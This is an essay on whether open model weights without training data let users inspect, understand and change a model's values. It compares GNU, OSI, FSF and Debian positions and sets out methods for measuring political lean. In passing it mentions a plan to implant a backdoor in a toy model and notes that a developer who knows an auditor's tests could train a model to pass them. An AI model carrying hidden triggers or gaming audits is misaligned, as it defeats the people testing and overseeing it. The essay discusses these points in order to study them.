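# Does releasing an AI model's weights without its training data give users real control over its values?

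## What is released with a model, and what would it mean to control its values?

Open-weight language models are AI models that anyone can download and run. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its architecture determine its outputs. Most of these developers keep the training data private, and usually the training code too. A user with the weights can run the model on their own machines, adapt it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take the copy back. However, the user cannot look up which texts went into the model or repeat the training.

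Developers now release the weights of models close to the front of the field. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common scale of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was at a level that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, it reported customers as saying that open weights "put them in control of their AI". Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safe open-weight models as public goods that "make training choices inspectable".

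The free-software movement has argued since the 1980s that users need a program's source code to control it. A language model has no obvious source code. The long process of making one leaves behind several things, and the developer may publish or withhold any of them.

### How developers make a model, and what each stage leaves

Training starts with text that developers collect from across the internet. They remove duplicates and unwanted pages, then split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This leaves a dataset and the code that filtered it. The filter can matter as much as the source, and someone who knew only that the data came from the web would not know what was removed. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites work by Dodge and colleagues, who found that filtering for C4, a well-known collection of web text, removed a disproportionate share of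 the text associated with minorities.

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a passage. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token xₜ after seeing the tokens before it. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

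Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. It may respond to a question about immigration with an answer, five more questions, or the rest of a newspaper column in whatever voice the opening words suggest. The developer also has the training code, with its settings and logs, and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. The artefacts from this step are the examples and another checkpoint. There are far fewer examples than pretraining documents, but each one directly shows the model how to respond.

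The developer next uses reinforcement learning or some other form of preference optimisation. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer that people chose. The developer then adjusts the main model so that its answers score well. This process produces the comparisons, the instructions to the raters, the reward model and another checkpoint. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the main model's weights directly on the pairs. For mathematics and programming, developers often use rewards that a computer can check, such as whether the code runs. An answer about immigration can't be checked that way, so training on it has to rely on somebody's preferences.

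The final weights carry the net effect of all this in one set of numbers, with no mark to show which stage contributed what.

### What developers publish

Users can reach the most closed models only through the developer's servers. One example is Claude Fable 5.2, the proprietary model at the top of Raschka's comparison. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists its model family as available through a chat window and an API, which lets other software send requests, with no weights to download. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model, but only on the developer's machines and terms, and the developer can still change or withdraw the underlying model.

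Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of a model released as final weights. Moonshot AI promised "the full model weights" by 4 November 2026 in the Kimi announcement, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that they were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, much more post-training, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. An outsider can therefore ask both models the same question and see what the extra training changed, but neither download contains the tasks and rewards used in that training. Amazon similarly released Ergo's weights on 1 December, and customers can run the model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data.

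Some developers publish the base model, the version from before post-training, along with the finished one. Meta did so with Llama 3.1 in 2024. The base model is useful to anyone concerned with values because they can train a different assistant from it instead of working against the finished model's existing behavior.

A fuller kind of release adds the training code and an account of the data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a model with 16 billion parameters (weights), released with checkpoints from every major training stage, training settings, code and "data mixtures", which list what data went into each stage. Its developers call the model fully open. Such a list can substitute for the data only if outsiders can obtain everything it names, so the boundary between this level and releasing the data itself is unclear. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains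 the usual definition of open-source software, set its standard for open-source AI at about this level, and people still dispute that decision.

A full release also includes the training data. The most thorough current example is Apertus 1.5, which a group led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the country's supercomputing centre released in October 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) lists separate downloads for the base model and for the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The team also publishes the fine-tuning examples, a pool of scored answers, the preference pairs drawn from that pool, and the code for training and evaluation. Anyone can download the training datasets, with versions and licences recorded. The team publishes the charter that guided the alignment stages too, and counts "open values" as a separate part of openness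 alongside weights, data, code and recipes.

Ai2, an American non-profit institute, works in the same way. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from the developers' side, lists training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs among the things released with that model. When Ai2 introduced Olmicro, a suite of five small models, in November 2026, it noted that researchers can resume training from an intermediate checkpoint with a different recipe, which final weights do not permit.

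| Level of release | Final weights | Base weights | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | No | No | No | No |
| Final weights only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Base and final weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weights with code and a description of the data | Yes | Often | Yes | Described |
| Full release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A user who insists on a full release currently gives up some capability, because fully open models trail open-weight ones, according to Xu and colleagues. The larger of the fully open Apertus models has 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot puts its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion class.

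Evidence from Ul Islam and Zaman suggests that open-weight developers say very little about the data they withhold. They checked the documentation of 41 models against 24 requirements concerning pretraining. The 27 open-weight models met an average of 5.2 requirements, while the 14 more open models met 16.1. They acknowledge that part of this gap exists because they grouped the models by access to code and data. Of the 27 open-weight models, 23 came with a figure for the size of the dataset, but only five came with an adequate account of how the developer acquired it, and none with a sufficient breakdown by subject area. None came with the training code or enough information for outsiders to replicate the data. A reader can learn from such documentation how many trillion tokens a model was trained on, but that figure doesn't help predict what the model will say about immigration.

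Disclosure is not improving either. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta listed the data sources and their proportions for the first Llama model but has not given an equivalent list for the later versions in the audit. Even full releases had gaps. Only three of the 14 more open models met the requirement on subject areas, though an outsider with the data can do the counting. The audit leaves out post-training, so it cannot show how much developers disclose about the examples and preferences that most directly shape an assistant's manner.

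### Four freedoms and the two jobs of source code

The free-software movement's standard comes from the GNU Project, which Richard Stallman started in 1983 to build an operating system that users would be free to change. The project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose (freedom 0); to study how it works and change it (freedom 1); to redistribute copies (freedom 2); and to distribute your modified versions (freedom 3). The GNU Project says that with these freedoms "the users (both individually and collectively) control the program", and that without them the developer controls the program and, through it, the users.

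Freedoms 0 and 2 need little more than permission and a working copy. Freedoms 1 and 3 need source code because it is the form of a program that people can read. Programmers write the source code, and another program, the compiler, translates it into instructions for the machine. A company can sell only the translated version, and it will still run.

Suppose a bank uses a program to sort loan applications, and one line of its source code rejects everyone from certain postcodes. Someone with the source code can find and understand that line, delete it and recompile the program, probably within minutes on an ordinary computer. If they have only the machine instructions, they must work out the rule through painstaking analysis or by submitting test applications and seeing which ones fail.

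People can read source code and easily rebuild the program from it. For ordinary software the same text serves both purposes, and there is seldom any reason to separate them, but the GNU Project's rules protect both. They define source code as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in" and exclude deliberately obfuscated code, which a compiler accepts but a person cannot follow. The GNU Project also rejects devices that block a user's modified version from running, on the view that a freedom counts only if users can exercise it in practice.

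The word "collectively" in the GNU Project's account is important for AI. Most people who use free software cannot program and never look at its source. They benefit because others can. A volunteer finds the postcode rule, a contractor removes it, and freedom 3 lets either of them give the corrected version to everybody else. Control over a model could work the same way. A university group might test how a model handles political questions, a company might retrain it, and a school with no technical staff could choose between the resulting versions. The fair test of open weights is therefore whether somebody independent of the developer, whom users could turn to, can do this work, even if the average user cannot. If the work is so expensive that only a handful of companies can pay for it, collective control is weak too.

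Source code lets people read a program, rebuild it and change it. A model's weights can't be read, at least in the plain sense, because they are billions or trillions of numbers, and no line among them corresponds to the postcode rule. The weights aren't enough to rebuild the model either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data. But users can change the weights through further training. With ordinary software, specialists alter the machine instructions directly only as a last resort. With models, changing the weights directly is normal practice, and it is how Moonshot got from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

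A person can read training data only in pieces. The first Apertus model, from 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 85,000 years to read all of it without a break. Software can search the data, but a harder problem is that web pages are not instructions. Someone who finds ten thousand articles hostile to immigration in a dataset still can't be sure how the model will answer, whereas someone who finds the postcode line in the loan program knows what the program will do.

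Post-training material is closer to readable source code than web text is. A preference pair that marks one answer about immigration as better than another is almost a rule, and so is a charter or a set of instructions to raters. This suggests that, for values, which data a developer releases may matter more than how much. A developer who published every preference pair but withheld the web text might tell users more about the model's politics than one who did the reverse.

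No single part of a model is both readable and enough to rebuild the model cheaply. A user who has the data, the code and the computers can rebuild it, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Values, and three kinds of control over them

A model's values here are the stances and priorities it shows consistently when a question calls for a judgement, such as "Should our country admit fewer immigrants?", rather than a fact, such as "How many people moved to Canada last year?" This definition does not assume that the model has an inner life.

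A single answer to that second question shows little about a model's values, because the wording of answers is partly random. Asking it several hundred times, in different words and languages, sometimes as a worried parent and sometimes as a student with an essay to write, can reveal patterns. If most of the answers favor lower immigration, that is a stance. If they nearly always begin with wages and hardly ever mention refugees, that is a priority, even if no answer takes a side. A model that presents both cases without choosing one also has a value in this sense, because it prioritizes even-handedness over giving the user a verdict. If the answer changes with the apparent politics of the person asking, the model has no consistent stance on immigration, though it may tend to agree with whoever is asking.

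Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system around it, which may add standing instructions, web search and filters that block some inputs or outputs. When a chatbot on a company's website refuses to discuss immigration, the refusal may come from a filter rather than the weights. A user who runs downloaded weights can remove or replace these additions, and so see more clearly how the model behaves on its own. This is an advantage over API access, and it doesn't require the training data.

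Users may have some parts of control over a model's values without having others. Suppose a public library wants to offer residents an assistant that does not lean either way on immigration.

Inspecting means finding out what the model's values are. The library, or a group it trusts, needs to know whether the assistant leans toward one side, including in languages and phrasings that nobody on the staff thought to try.

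Understanding means finding out where a value came from. A lean might come from the mix of newspapers in the pretraining data, a few hundred fine-tuning answers written by the same contractor, or a line in the raters' instructions. Freedom 1 uses the word "study" to cover both inspecting and understanding. That is reasonable for a loan program, where finding the rule and finding its origin are nearly the same task, but for a model they can be very different tasks.

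Changing a model's values means getting it to answer differently without disturbing its other behaviour. The new answers also have to hold up under unfamiliar prompts and later training. The library could do some of this without understanding the cause of the lean, by fine-tuning the model on balanced answers about immigration until the library's tests no longer detected it. But if the lean came from a contractor who also wrote the examples on policing and welfare, the library would have corrected only one subject and would have no particular reason to check the other two.

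## Is the training data the source code of a model?

Freedom 1, the freedom to study and change a program, depends on having its source code. Licences define source code as the preferred form for making modifications, meaning the form a programmer would choose for changing the program. That form is easy to identify for the loan program, but for a language model it could be the weights, the training data, or some combination of these with the training code.

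If the weights are the source code, the library that wants a balanced assistant has what freedom 1 requires once it downloads an open-weight model, though it will have the usual difficulties of working with a large, badly documented program. If the training data is the source code, the library has only the equivalent of a compiled program.

### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) adopted version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition is based on the freedoms to use, study, modify and share an AI system, and it explicitly counts changing the system's output as modification. The OSI says people need the preferred form for making modifications to exercise these freedoms, which for machine learning consists of parameters, code and "data information".

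The parameters are the weights and any other learned settings. The code must be the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data. Data information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe where all the training data came from and how they selected, filtered and labelled it. They must also list all the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. They may withhold data they cannot share, such as medical records, if they describe it.

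Weights alone don't meet this standard. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) applies the same requirements to anything labelled "open source weights", which must come with the data information and code used to produce them. A release of only the final weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, therefore doesn't qualify, however permissive its licence. According to OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, argued that open source is a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't.

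The Open Source Initiative (OSI) tested its drafts on existing models. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists five that passed: Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from Ai2, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, came with incompatible terms, or both.

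OSI cautions, with good reason, that these results are not certifications. According to its own history of the drafting, volunteers reviewed 13 systems, but most could not finish because they couldn't find the necessary documentation. LLM360 certified itself. The results are better evidence of which systems OSI meant its definition to include than of how much an outsider could do with each model.

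The definition is also unclear about the data that matters most for values. In its answers to common questions, OSI includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form, but the definition itself requires only a description of all the data, plus lists of what is public or obtainable elsewhere. Suppose a developer pays contractors to write 10,000 answers to political questions and owns the rights to them. These may be the most useful files in the project for the library, but they are neither public nor for sale. Under a literal reading of the definition, the developer could describe the answers without publishing them, but under OSI's explanation it would have to publish them.

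The phrase "substantially equivalent" has a similar problem, because OSI doesn't specify which similarities count. A rebuilt model might match the original on every test of mathematics and programming but lean toward the opposite view on immigration.

### How training data ended up outside the requirement

In early 2024, OSI asked volunteers to examine four systems that their makers described as open: Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV, a library for computer vision. The volunteers voted on which components people needed in order to use, study, modify and share each system. Training code and parameters came out as "required", code for preparing the data as "likely required", and the training datasets as only "maybe required".

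OSI then drew a line between "likely" and "maybe". OSI says the line was arbitrary and was meant to test whether a definition without a dataset requirement could exclude models like Llama but still include Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States. The finished definition does both, as OSI had hoped. OSI's board had also set a deadline of October 2024 and insisted that some real systems meet the definition, partly because it feared that European regulators would otherwise write their own.

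OSI chose the cut-off by looking at which models ended up on each side. This is a defensible way to make a usable standard, but it is weaker as an argument about what source code is. The volunteers' votes do give some evidence that practitioners care more about training code than about datasets.

OSI has not yet revised the definition. Its website still listed version 1.0, with no successor, when OSI published *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December. But OSI is gathering opinions. In *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), it invited people to small discussions about the definition's future, with meetings scheduled for October in Raleigh and Barcelona.

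### Whether training is a kind of programming

The security researcher Bruce Schneier thinks the definition of open source AI is wrong about what counts as source code. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, Schneier (2024) argued that for a neural network, "the training data is the source code", because the data is how the model gets programmed. A reader added in the comments that the weights are like machine code, a list of numbers that makes a suitable machine carry out a certain program. On this view, publishing weights alone is like giving away a compiled program. Schneier would call such releases "open weights" and keep "open source" for releases that include the training data.

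OSI rejects the premise by contrasting language models with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel's source code, and others can read it and reliably rebuild the working program from it. A language model picks up its behaviour during training, often in ways its developers can't predict or explain. Even they would struggle to repeat the training and get the same model.

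The argument about prediction has some force, since a reader can't work out what the model will do from web pages in the way that they can work out what the loan program will do from the postcode line. The argument about repetition seems weaker. Ordinary programs also come out slightly different when someone compiles them twice, for instance because the compiler records the time, but their source code still counts as source code. The library only needs an assistant that behaves much the same apart from the change it wanted, not an identical copy.

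Both sides also treat "training data" as one kind of thing. OSI's description fits web text, since almost nobody who wrote it was trying to instruct a language model. Schneier's description fits preference pairs and other post-training examples much better, and "programming" is a fair word for what developers do with those.

Source code can also be something other than instructions. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used free operating system, already applies the term to drawings, office documents and layered image files, as Wouter Verhelst (2025) pointed out in a debate among its members. The layered image is a helpful comparison for training data. An artist can export it as a flat picture that anyone can view and even retouch, but would go back to the layers to move a figure out from behind a tree. Verhelst concluded that equating training data with source code was not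 "too wild a thing to do".

Verhelst was answering Aigars Mahinovs, who argued from copyright law that a model derives from the training software but not from the training data. Mahinovs concluded that Debian should reconsider how to treat data. Verhelst objected that models can often reproduce copyrighted works almost word for word.

A critic of OSI's draft trained a small network of five million parameters to memorise and emit source code. The critic presented it in the forum thread *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* to show that the draft ignored the legal status of training data. The weights of such a model do little more than store its data. A general language model is different because its training blends an enormous number of texts and retains most of them only in part. Still, the example makes it hard to argue that data and weights are always separate.

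Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends users' rights in software, is one of the firmest opponents of the Open Source AI Definition, but he accepts that the compiler analogy is imperfect. He describes training as "highly lossy compression" of data into a table of numbers. Kühn (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that the result is philosophically much more complicated than a compiled program and its source, which seems right.

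### The case for requiring the data anyway

The Free Software Foundation asks for the training data without relying on the analogy to source code. Its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) reported that the Foundation had set up a working group on machine learning and published a preliminary statement in October 2024. According to FOSS Force, a news site about free software, the Foundation will not call a machine-learning application free unless users have the four freedoms over all its training data and the scripts that process it.

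In the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a defender of OSI's position replied that OSI and the FSF agree on the essential point, that data isn't source code "in the usual sense". Even if they do, they draw different conclusions. If a hospital trains a model on patient records that it can't publish, the FSF would call the application nonfree, though perhaps ethically excusable to use, while OSI could call the model open source.

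Even in the excusable case, the Foundation says users must get the application in a form that supports "incremental training, or retraining differently from scratch, or both" (quoted in FOSS Force, 2025). The Foundation recognises that people can modify a model by training it further from its existing weights, a point that OSI and the companies that favour open weights also stress. But it doesn't conclude that the weights are enough to make the application free.

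The person who started the forum thread gave a better reason for wanting the data than any comparison with compilers. Developers of many nonfree models put most of their work into collecting and curating data, and outsiders can't contribute to work they can't see. On this view, the preferred-form test is a rule about equality, under which users should get what the developer has. OSI similarly explains its own definition as giving everyone the same ability as the original developers to fork a system (make an independent version of it). A weights-only release fails that standard whether or not data is really source code. For example, only the developer, not the library, can search the training data for an explanation when a model gives a strange answer about immigration.

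An OSI supporter could reply that users and developers were never fully equal. A developer of ordinary software also remembers why they wrote each line, and has private test results and colleagues to ask, none of which a licence requires them to share. The disagreement is then about whether training data is more like the program or the developer's background knowledge, and it's hard to see a preference dataset as mere background knowledge.

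The Foundation has not finished its criteria. Its executive director, Kooyman, and its licensing manager, Siewicz, called them a work in progress in their presentation, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, and told the audience that they didn't have all the answers. While that work continues, the *Machine Learning Team* of the Free Software Directory, the Foundation's catalogue of free software, evaluates only the software component of machine-learning applications.

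In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation (FSF) called on Anthropic, whose training data apparently included a book about Richard Stallman, to share "complete training inputs with every user", as Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* reported. In April its licensing manager said that to control their computing, users need complete training inputs, training settings, the trained model and the software's source code, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. Releasing only information about the training data would therefore not satisfy the FSF.

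Kühn's main complaint is that OSI's definition does not enable the public to reproduce the systems it covers. He blames OSI's decision that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless, and thinks it should have issued recommendations instead. His ideal is a model trained only on publicly available data under free licences, but he says he doesn't "know for sure (yet)" whether this is the only way to respect users' rights. He thinks there may be an acceptable compromise, and expects the best minds in the field to need at least a decade to find it.

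This substantial concession leaves Kühn with a strong case that OSI acted too soon and a weaker one that it chose the wrong requirements. The first case has since grown stronger. Developers have published complete releases such as Apertus 1.5, and OSI itself, in its 2025 report, welcomed the Common Pile, an open training dataset from EleutherAI. Some good models would now meet a definition that required the data.

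### Debian's withdrawn proposal

Debian came closest to turning the stricter view into a rule. Software in the main section of its archive must meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which OSI used as the basis for its original definition of open source in the 1990s. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who had also served in OSI's Llama 2 working group, wanted members to settle how the guidelines apply to AI.

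Under the proposal recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), Debian would not regard models released under a free licence but without their original training data or training program as compliant, and would keep them out of its main section. The proposal left open whether they could go in the separate section for nonfree material. Eight members seconded it, and discussion opened on 21 April 2025. In supporting notes in Debian's *Appendix C.1*, Zhou observed that a model might satisfy OSI's definition and still fail this test.

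The proposal did not make clear whether the training data had to be in Debian's own archive or only available somewhere. A reader of the Linux news site LWN, geofft (2025), noted in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* that one prominent Debian member assumed it had to be in the archive. Storing such enormous datasets on its own servers would be a heavy burden for a volunteer project. It was also unclear what should happen to a model whose data anyone could read but nobody could legally redistribute.

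Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May, before any vote. In *withdrawing Proposal A*, a message to the mailing list, Zhou (2025) explained that the community was "underprepared" to vote. People with other views had had too little time to write competing options, which would make any result less convincing. Nobody knew which existing Debian packages the rule would affect, and Zhou expected to need a couple of months to find out. If a rival option suddenly gained enough sponsors, Zhou wanted the proposal back on the ballot.

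None of these reasons involved a change of mind about training data. Days before, Zhou had told the list that the proposal was mature and the alternatives were premature. Sam Hartman (2025) withdrew a competing option the same day to avoid an accidental vote, and Russ Allbery (2025) supported the decision, admitting that members, including Allbery, had not thought the matter through as well as they had believed. The episode was therefore not a victory for either side. Debian members did pass a resolution about AI in August 2026, but it concerned contributors' use of generative AI in their work for the project, not training data (Slashdot, *Debian Decides*).

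### The argument from what people modify

Some developers and companies, including Red Hat, think even OSI asks for too much. They consider the weights the preferred form for modification because the weights are what people modify in practice. Microsoft (2026) relied on a similar idea in an August letter, which described open-weight models as models anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure".

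The best version of the argument that weights are source code relies on the licence test, which defines source code as the form in which a programmer would choose to change the work. Practitioners who want to change a language model rarely start by collecting its pretraining data. They train the existing weights further, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, although it presumably had all of K3's data. Developers' habits are the best evidence of their preferences. The analogy between weights and machine code fails here because programmers rarely edit compiled code.

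A contributor to the OSI forum thread *Training data access* added that a trained model isn't even analogous to binary code, because its calculations are exactly defined and are the same whether or not anyone knows the training data. On this view, nothing about how the model works is hidden from a person who has the weights.

OSI has trouble answering this because it accepts much the same premise. It states that training data is "important for studying" a model but isn't necessarily what practitioners use to modify one. If so, modification alone would hardly justify asking for information about the data. OSI's real reasons seem to be that users need this information to study the system's biases and to build their own version from different data. Those are good reasons, but they concern understanding and rebuilding a model more than editing it.

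One weakness of the argument from practice is that Moonshot used more than K3's weights to modify it. Moonshot also had its own training code, tasks and rewards, and it could look at how K3 had been trained. Its example therefore doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough.

The other weakness in the licence test is the word "modify". Zhou planned to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, in a toy model and see how people would repair it "by modifying the matrices and vectors" if those really were the preferred form. Nobody would do it by hand. They would write new training examples and let an algorithm adjust the weights. The weights change, but what the developer writes is data. In ordinary software, programmers edit the same text that defines the program, so there was no need for the licence test to distinguish the two.

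Anastasia Stasenko, founder of the AI company Pleias, goes further, arguing in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026) that there is no open-source AI in the sense that there is open-source software, and that the open-source tradition does not fit the problem. It may be more useful to ask what a developer would use to make a particular change.

### Three changes to one model

Imagine a developer who has an assistant's final weights, base weights and checkpoints, all the data and code, and a reasonable budget.

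Suppose the library wants its assistant to have a warmer tone. The developer would start with the final weights, collect some example answers in the new tone, and fine-tune briefly. A standing instruction might be enough, without any training. The original post-training examples would help keep the model's other behavior steady, but the developer could find or write substitutes. The developer wouldn't need to go through 15 trillion tokens of web text. For this change, the people who call the weights the preferred form for modification are right.

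Suppose the assistant argues for lower immigration because written instructions told raters to prefer answers about pressure on wages, and a user wants it to argue the opposite. The developer would rewrite the instructions, correct the affected preference pairs, and rerun preference optimisation from the checkpoint just before that stage. Swapping the labels on a pair reverses the direction that pair pushes the model. This is about as close as anyone gets to deleting the postcode rule from the loan program.

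A user with only the final weights would have to write new pairs and train the finished model to counteract its earlier training. That might well produce the desired answers on immigration, but, as with the contractor's examples, it could miss leanings on other subjects that came from the same source. The developer's preferred form for making this change is the post-training material and an earlier checkpoint. The change still doesn't require the web text, so a company could provide nearly everything useful for it without releasing the data that is legally hardest to share.

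Removing a belief that a model learned in pretraining is harder. Suppose thousands of news stories and forum posts have trained a model to treat immigrants as more likely to commit crime than other people. The belief might appear in its direct answers, in the villains of its short stories, and in its advice to a landlord choosing between tenants. Fine-tuning is the obvious tool for a user who only wants the model to stop stating the belief. To remove it from all these places, a developer with unlimited computing power would probably rebalance the pretraining data and train the model again. Even then, the developer might filter out the wrong documents, because no single document contains the belief the way a line of code contains a rule.

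Developers have limited computing power, so most would resume from an intermediate checkpoint with different data, or fine-tune the final weights and test the result widely. Experiments, rather than licence terms, have to establish whether fine-tuning removes such a belief or only stops the model from voicing it.

Cost explains much of the dispute. Editing source code is both the cleanest and the cheapest way to fix ordinary software, so the "preferred" form for making changes is clear. For a large model, the cleanest fix may start with the training data, while the affordable one starts with the weights. OSI and the companies that favour open weights look at what practitioners do on the budgets they have, whereas Schneier and the Free Software Foundation care about what users could do if developers released everything. When a model is small enough to retrain cheaply, the cleanest fix is much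 closer in cost to the affordable one, which strengthens the case for counting the pretraining data as source code.

How best to correct a lean also depends on where it came from. The developer can look at the training data before choosing a fix, but the library has only the weights, so it would have to choose a fix first and then test whether it had worked.

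## Can users find out a model's values from its weights?

Before the library can correct the model's lean on immigration, it has to find out that the lean exists. Anyone who has the weights can test for it by running the model, asking it questions and counting the answers, but nobody can find it just by reading the weights. Although people can also test a model this way through an API, having the weights makes the testing more reliable and lets users examine what happens inside the model as it produces an answer.

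### What a downloaded copy makes possible

Users who download a model can repeat last year's test on exactly the same model, and a sceptic can rerun it. If they use an API instead, the developer can change the model between tests, so a different result could come from new weights, a new filter or chance. Users with their own copy can also ask as many questions as their computers can handle, without the developer seeing them. This privacy matters because a developer who knows an auditor's test can train a model to pass it.

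Running the weights also lets users distinguish the model's own behavior from the effects of the service around it. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 10,030 politically sensitive questions about China. The downloaded model clearly refused only 13, but the same model was much stricter on its official website.

A tester who runs a model's weights controls the whole input, so they can write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue. This is called prefilling. Chat services normally let people write only their own side of the conversation. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic's API allowed prefilling, but the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not.

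A tester who has the weights can also see the probability of every possible next token, while a chat window shows only a single sampled answer. The tester can record the activations too, which are the numbers each layer of the network computes on the way to that answer.

The library should test the exact file it plans to use. Many people run quantised models, whose weights have been rounded to fit on cheaper hardware. R1-1776 is a DeepSeek model that the company Perplexity retrained to remove censorship. Rager and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of it refused questions on ten groups of topics that the unrounded version answered.

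### Measuring a stance from answers

To measure a model's stance, a tester writes questions that call for a judgement, words each one in several ways, and asks the model every version many times. The tester then scores each answer by which side it supports and averages the scores.

Suppose the library asks a model about immigration in four ways, 50 times each. An answer scores +1 if it favours fewer immigrants, −1 if it favours more, and 0 if it takes no side. The numbers here are invented.

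| Question | Fewer | More | No side | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should our country admit fewer immigrants? | 30 | 10 | 10 | +0.40 |
| Should our country admit more immigrants? | 12 | 28 | 10 | −0.32 |
| Is immigration too high, too low or about right? | 14 | 12 | 24 | +0.04 |
| I'm worried about my children's wages. Should we admit fewer immigrants? | 34 | 6 | 10 | +0.56 |

A tester who used only the first question would report a lean toward lower immigration, and one who used only the second would report the opposite. The model mostly says yes to both, 30 times to the first and 28 times to the second. The scores for these two questions average +0.04, close to no lean. The answers to the worried parent suggest that the model also tends to agree with whoever is asking. The average of all four scores is +0.17, but it falls to +0.04 without the answers to the parent, so the result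 depends partly on which questions the library includes.

Asking the first question more often wouldn't have revealed any of this. With 50 answers, the standard error of that score is about 0.11, far too small to explain a gap of 0.72 between the first two questions. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, separate the two sources of variation with a standard formula:

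Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

C is the score and s is the way the tester asks the question. The first term is the spread of answers to the same prompt, and the second is how much the average answer varies between prompts. Repeating a question helps only with the first term, so testers also need to try more wordings to address the second.

Real models can be at least as unstable as the invented one. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave four families of models multiple-choice questions about politics and values, and varied how they presented each question. They measured consistency as the share of versions that produced the most common answer. If five of eight versions produce "agree", consistency is 0.625. Consistency averaged 0.888 when they paraphrased the instructions but only 0.328 when they reordered the options. A model that spread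 its answers evenly over four options would score 0.25.

The same models also scored only 0.485 on factual questions when the answer options changed order, so much of the instability seems to come from the multiple-choice format.

Debevc and colleagues tried to cancel out such effects. They gave eight open-weight models the Political Compass Test, which uses a person's level of agreement with 62 statements to place them on an economic scale and a social scale, each from −10 to +10. For each set-up, they used 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer order and other details. Since they had the weights, they could read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A model that always picked the first option, regardless of content, would have scored +4.36 toward the authoritarian end.

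Even after all this averaging, most of the models still leaned left and libertarian. The smallest, with one billion parameters, scored near the centre, but its answers leaned left exactly as often as chance would predict. For the largest model in the same family, 71% of answers on economic statements leaned left. A score near the centre can therefore mean that a model is even-handed or that it is barely responding to the questions.

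A model can also give mild answers and still lean to one side. When Debevc and colleagues told that larger model to answer as a centrist, it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of the economic statements, down from 61%, but 64% of its answers were still left-leaning. A library that told its assistant to be moderate might get much the same lean in milder words.

Larger models seem to answer more consistently. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on parliamentary motions and found that rephrasing the request sometimes flipped a smaller model's vote but rarely a larger one's. The overall political pattern persisted in both. *MillStone* (2025) cites earlier research in which large models were consistent in their value judgements across paraphrases and languages, sometimes more so than people.

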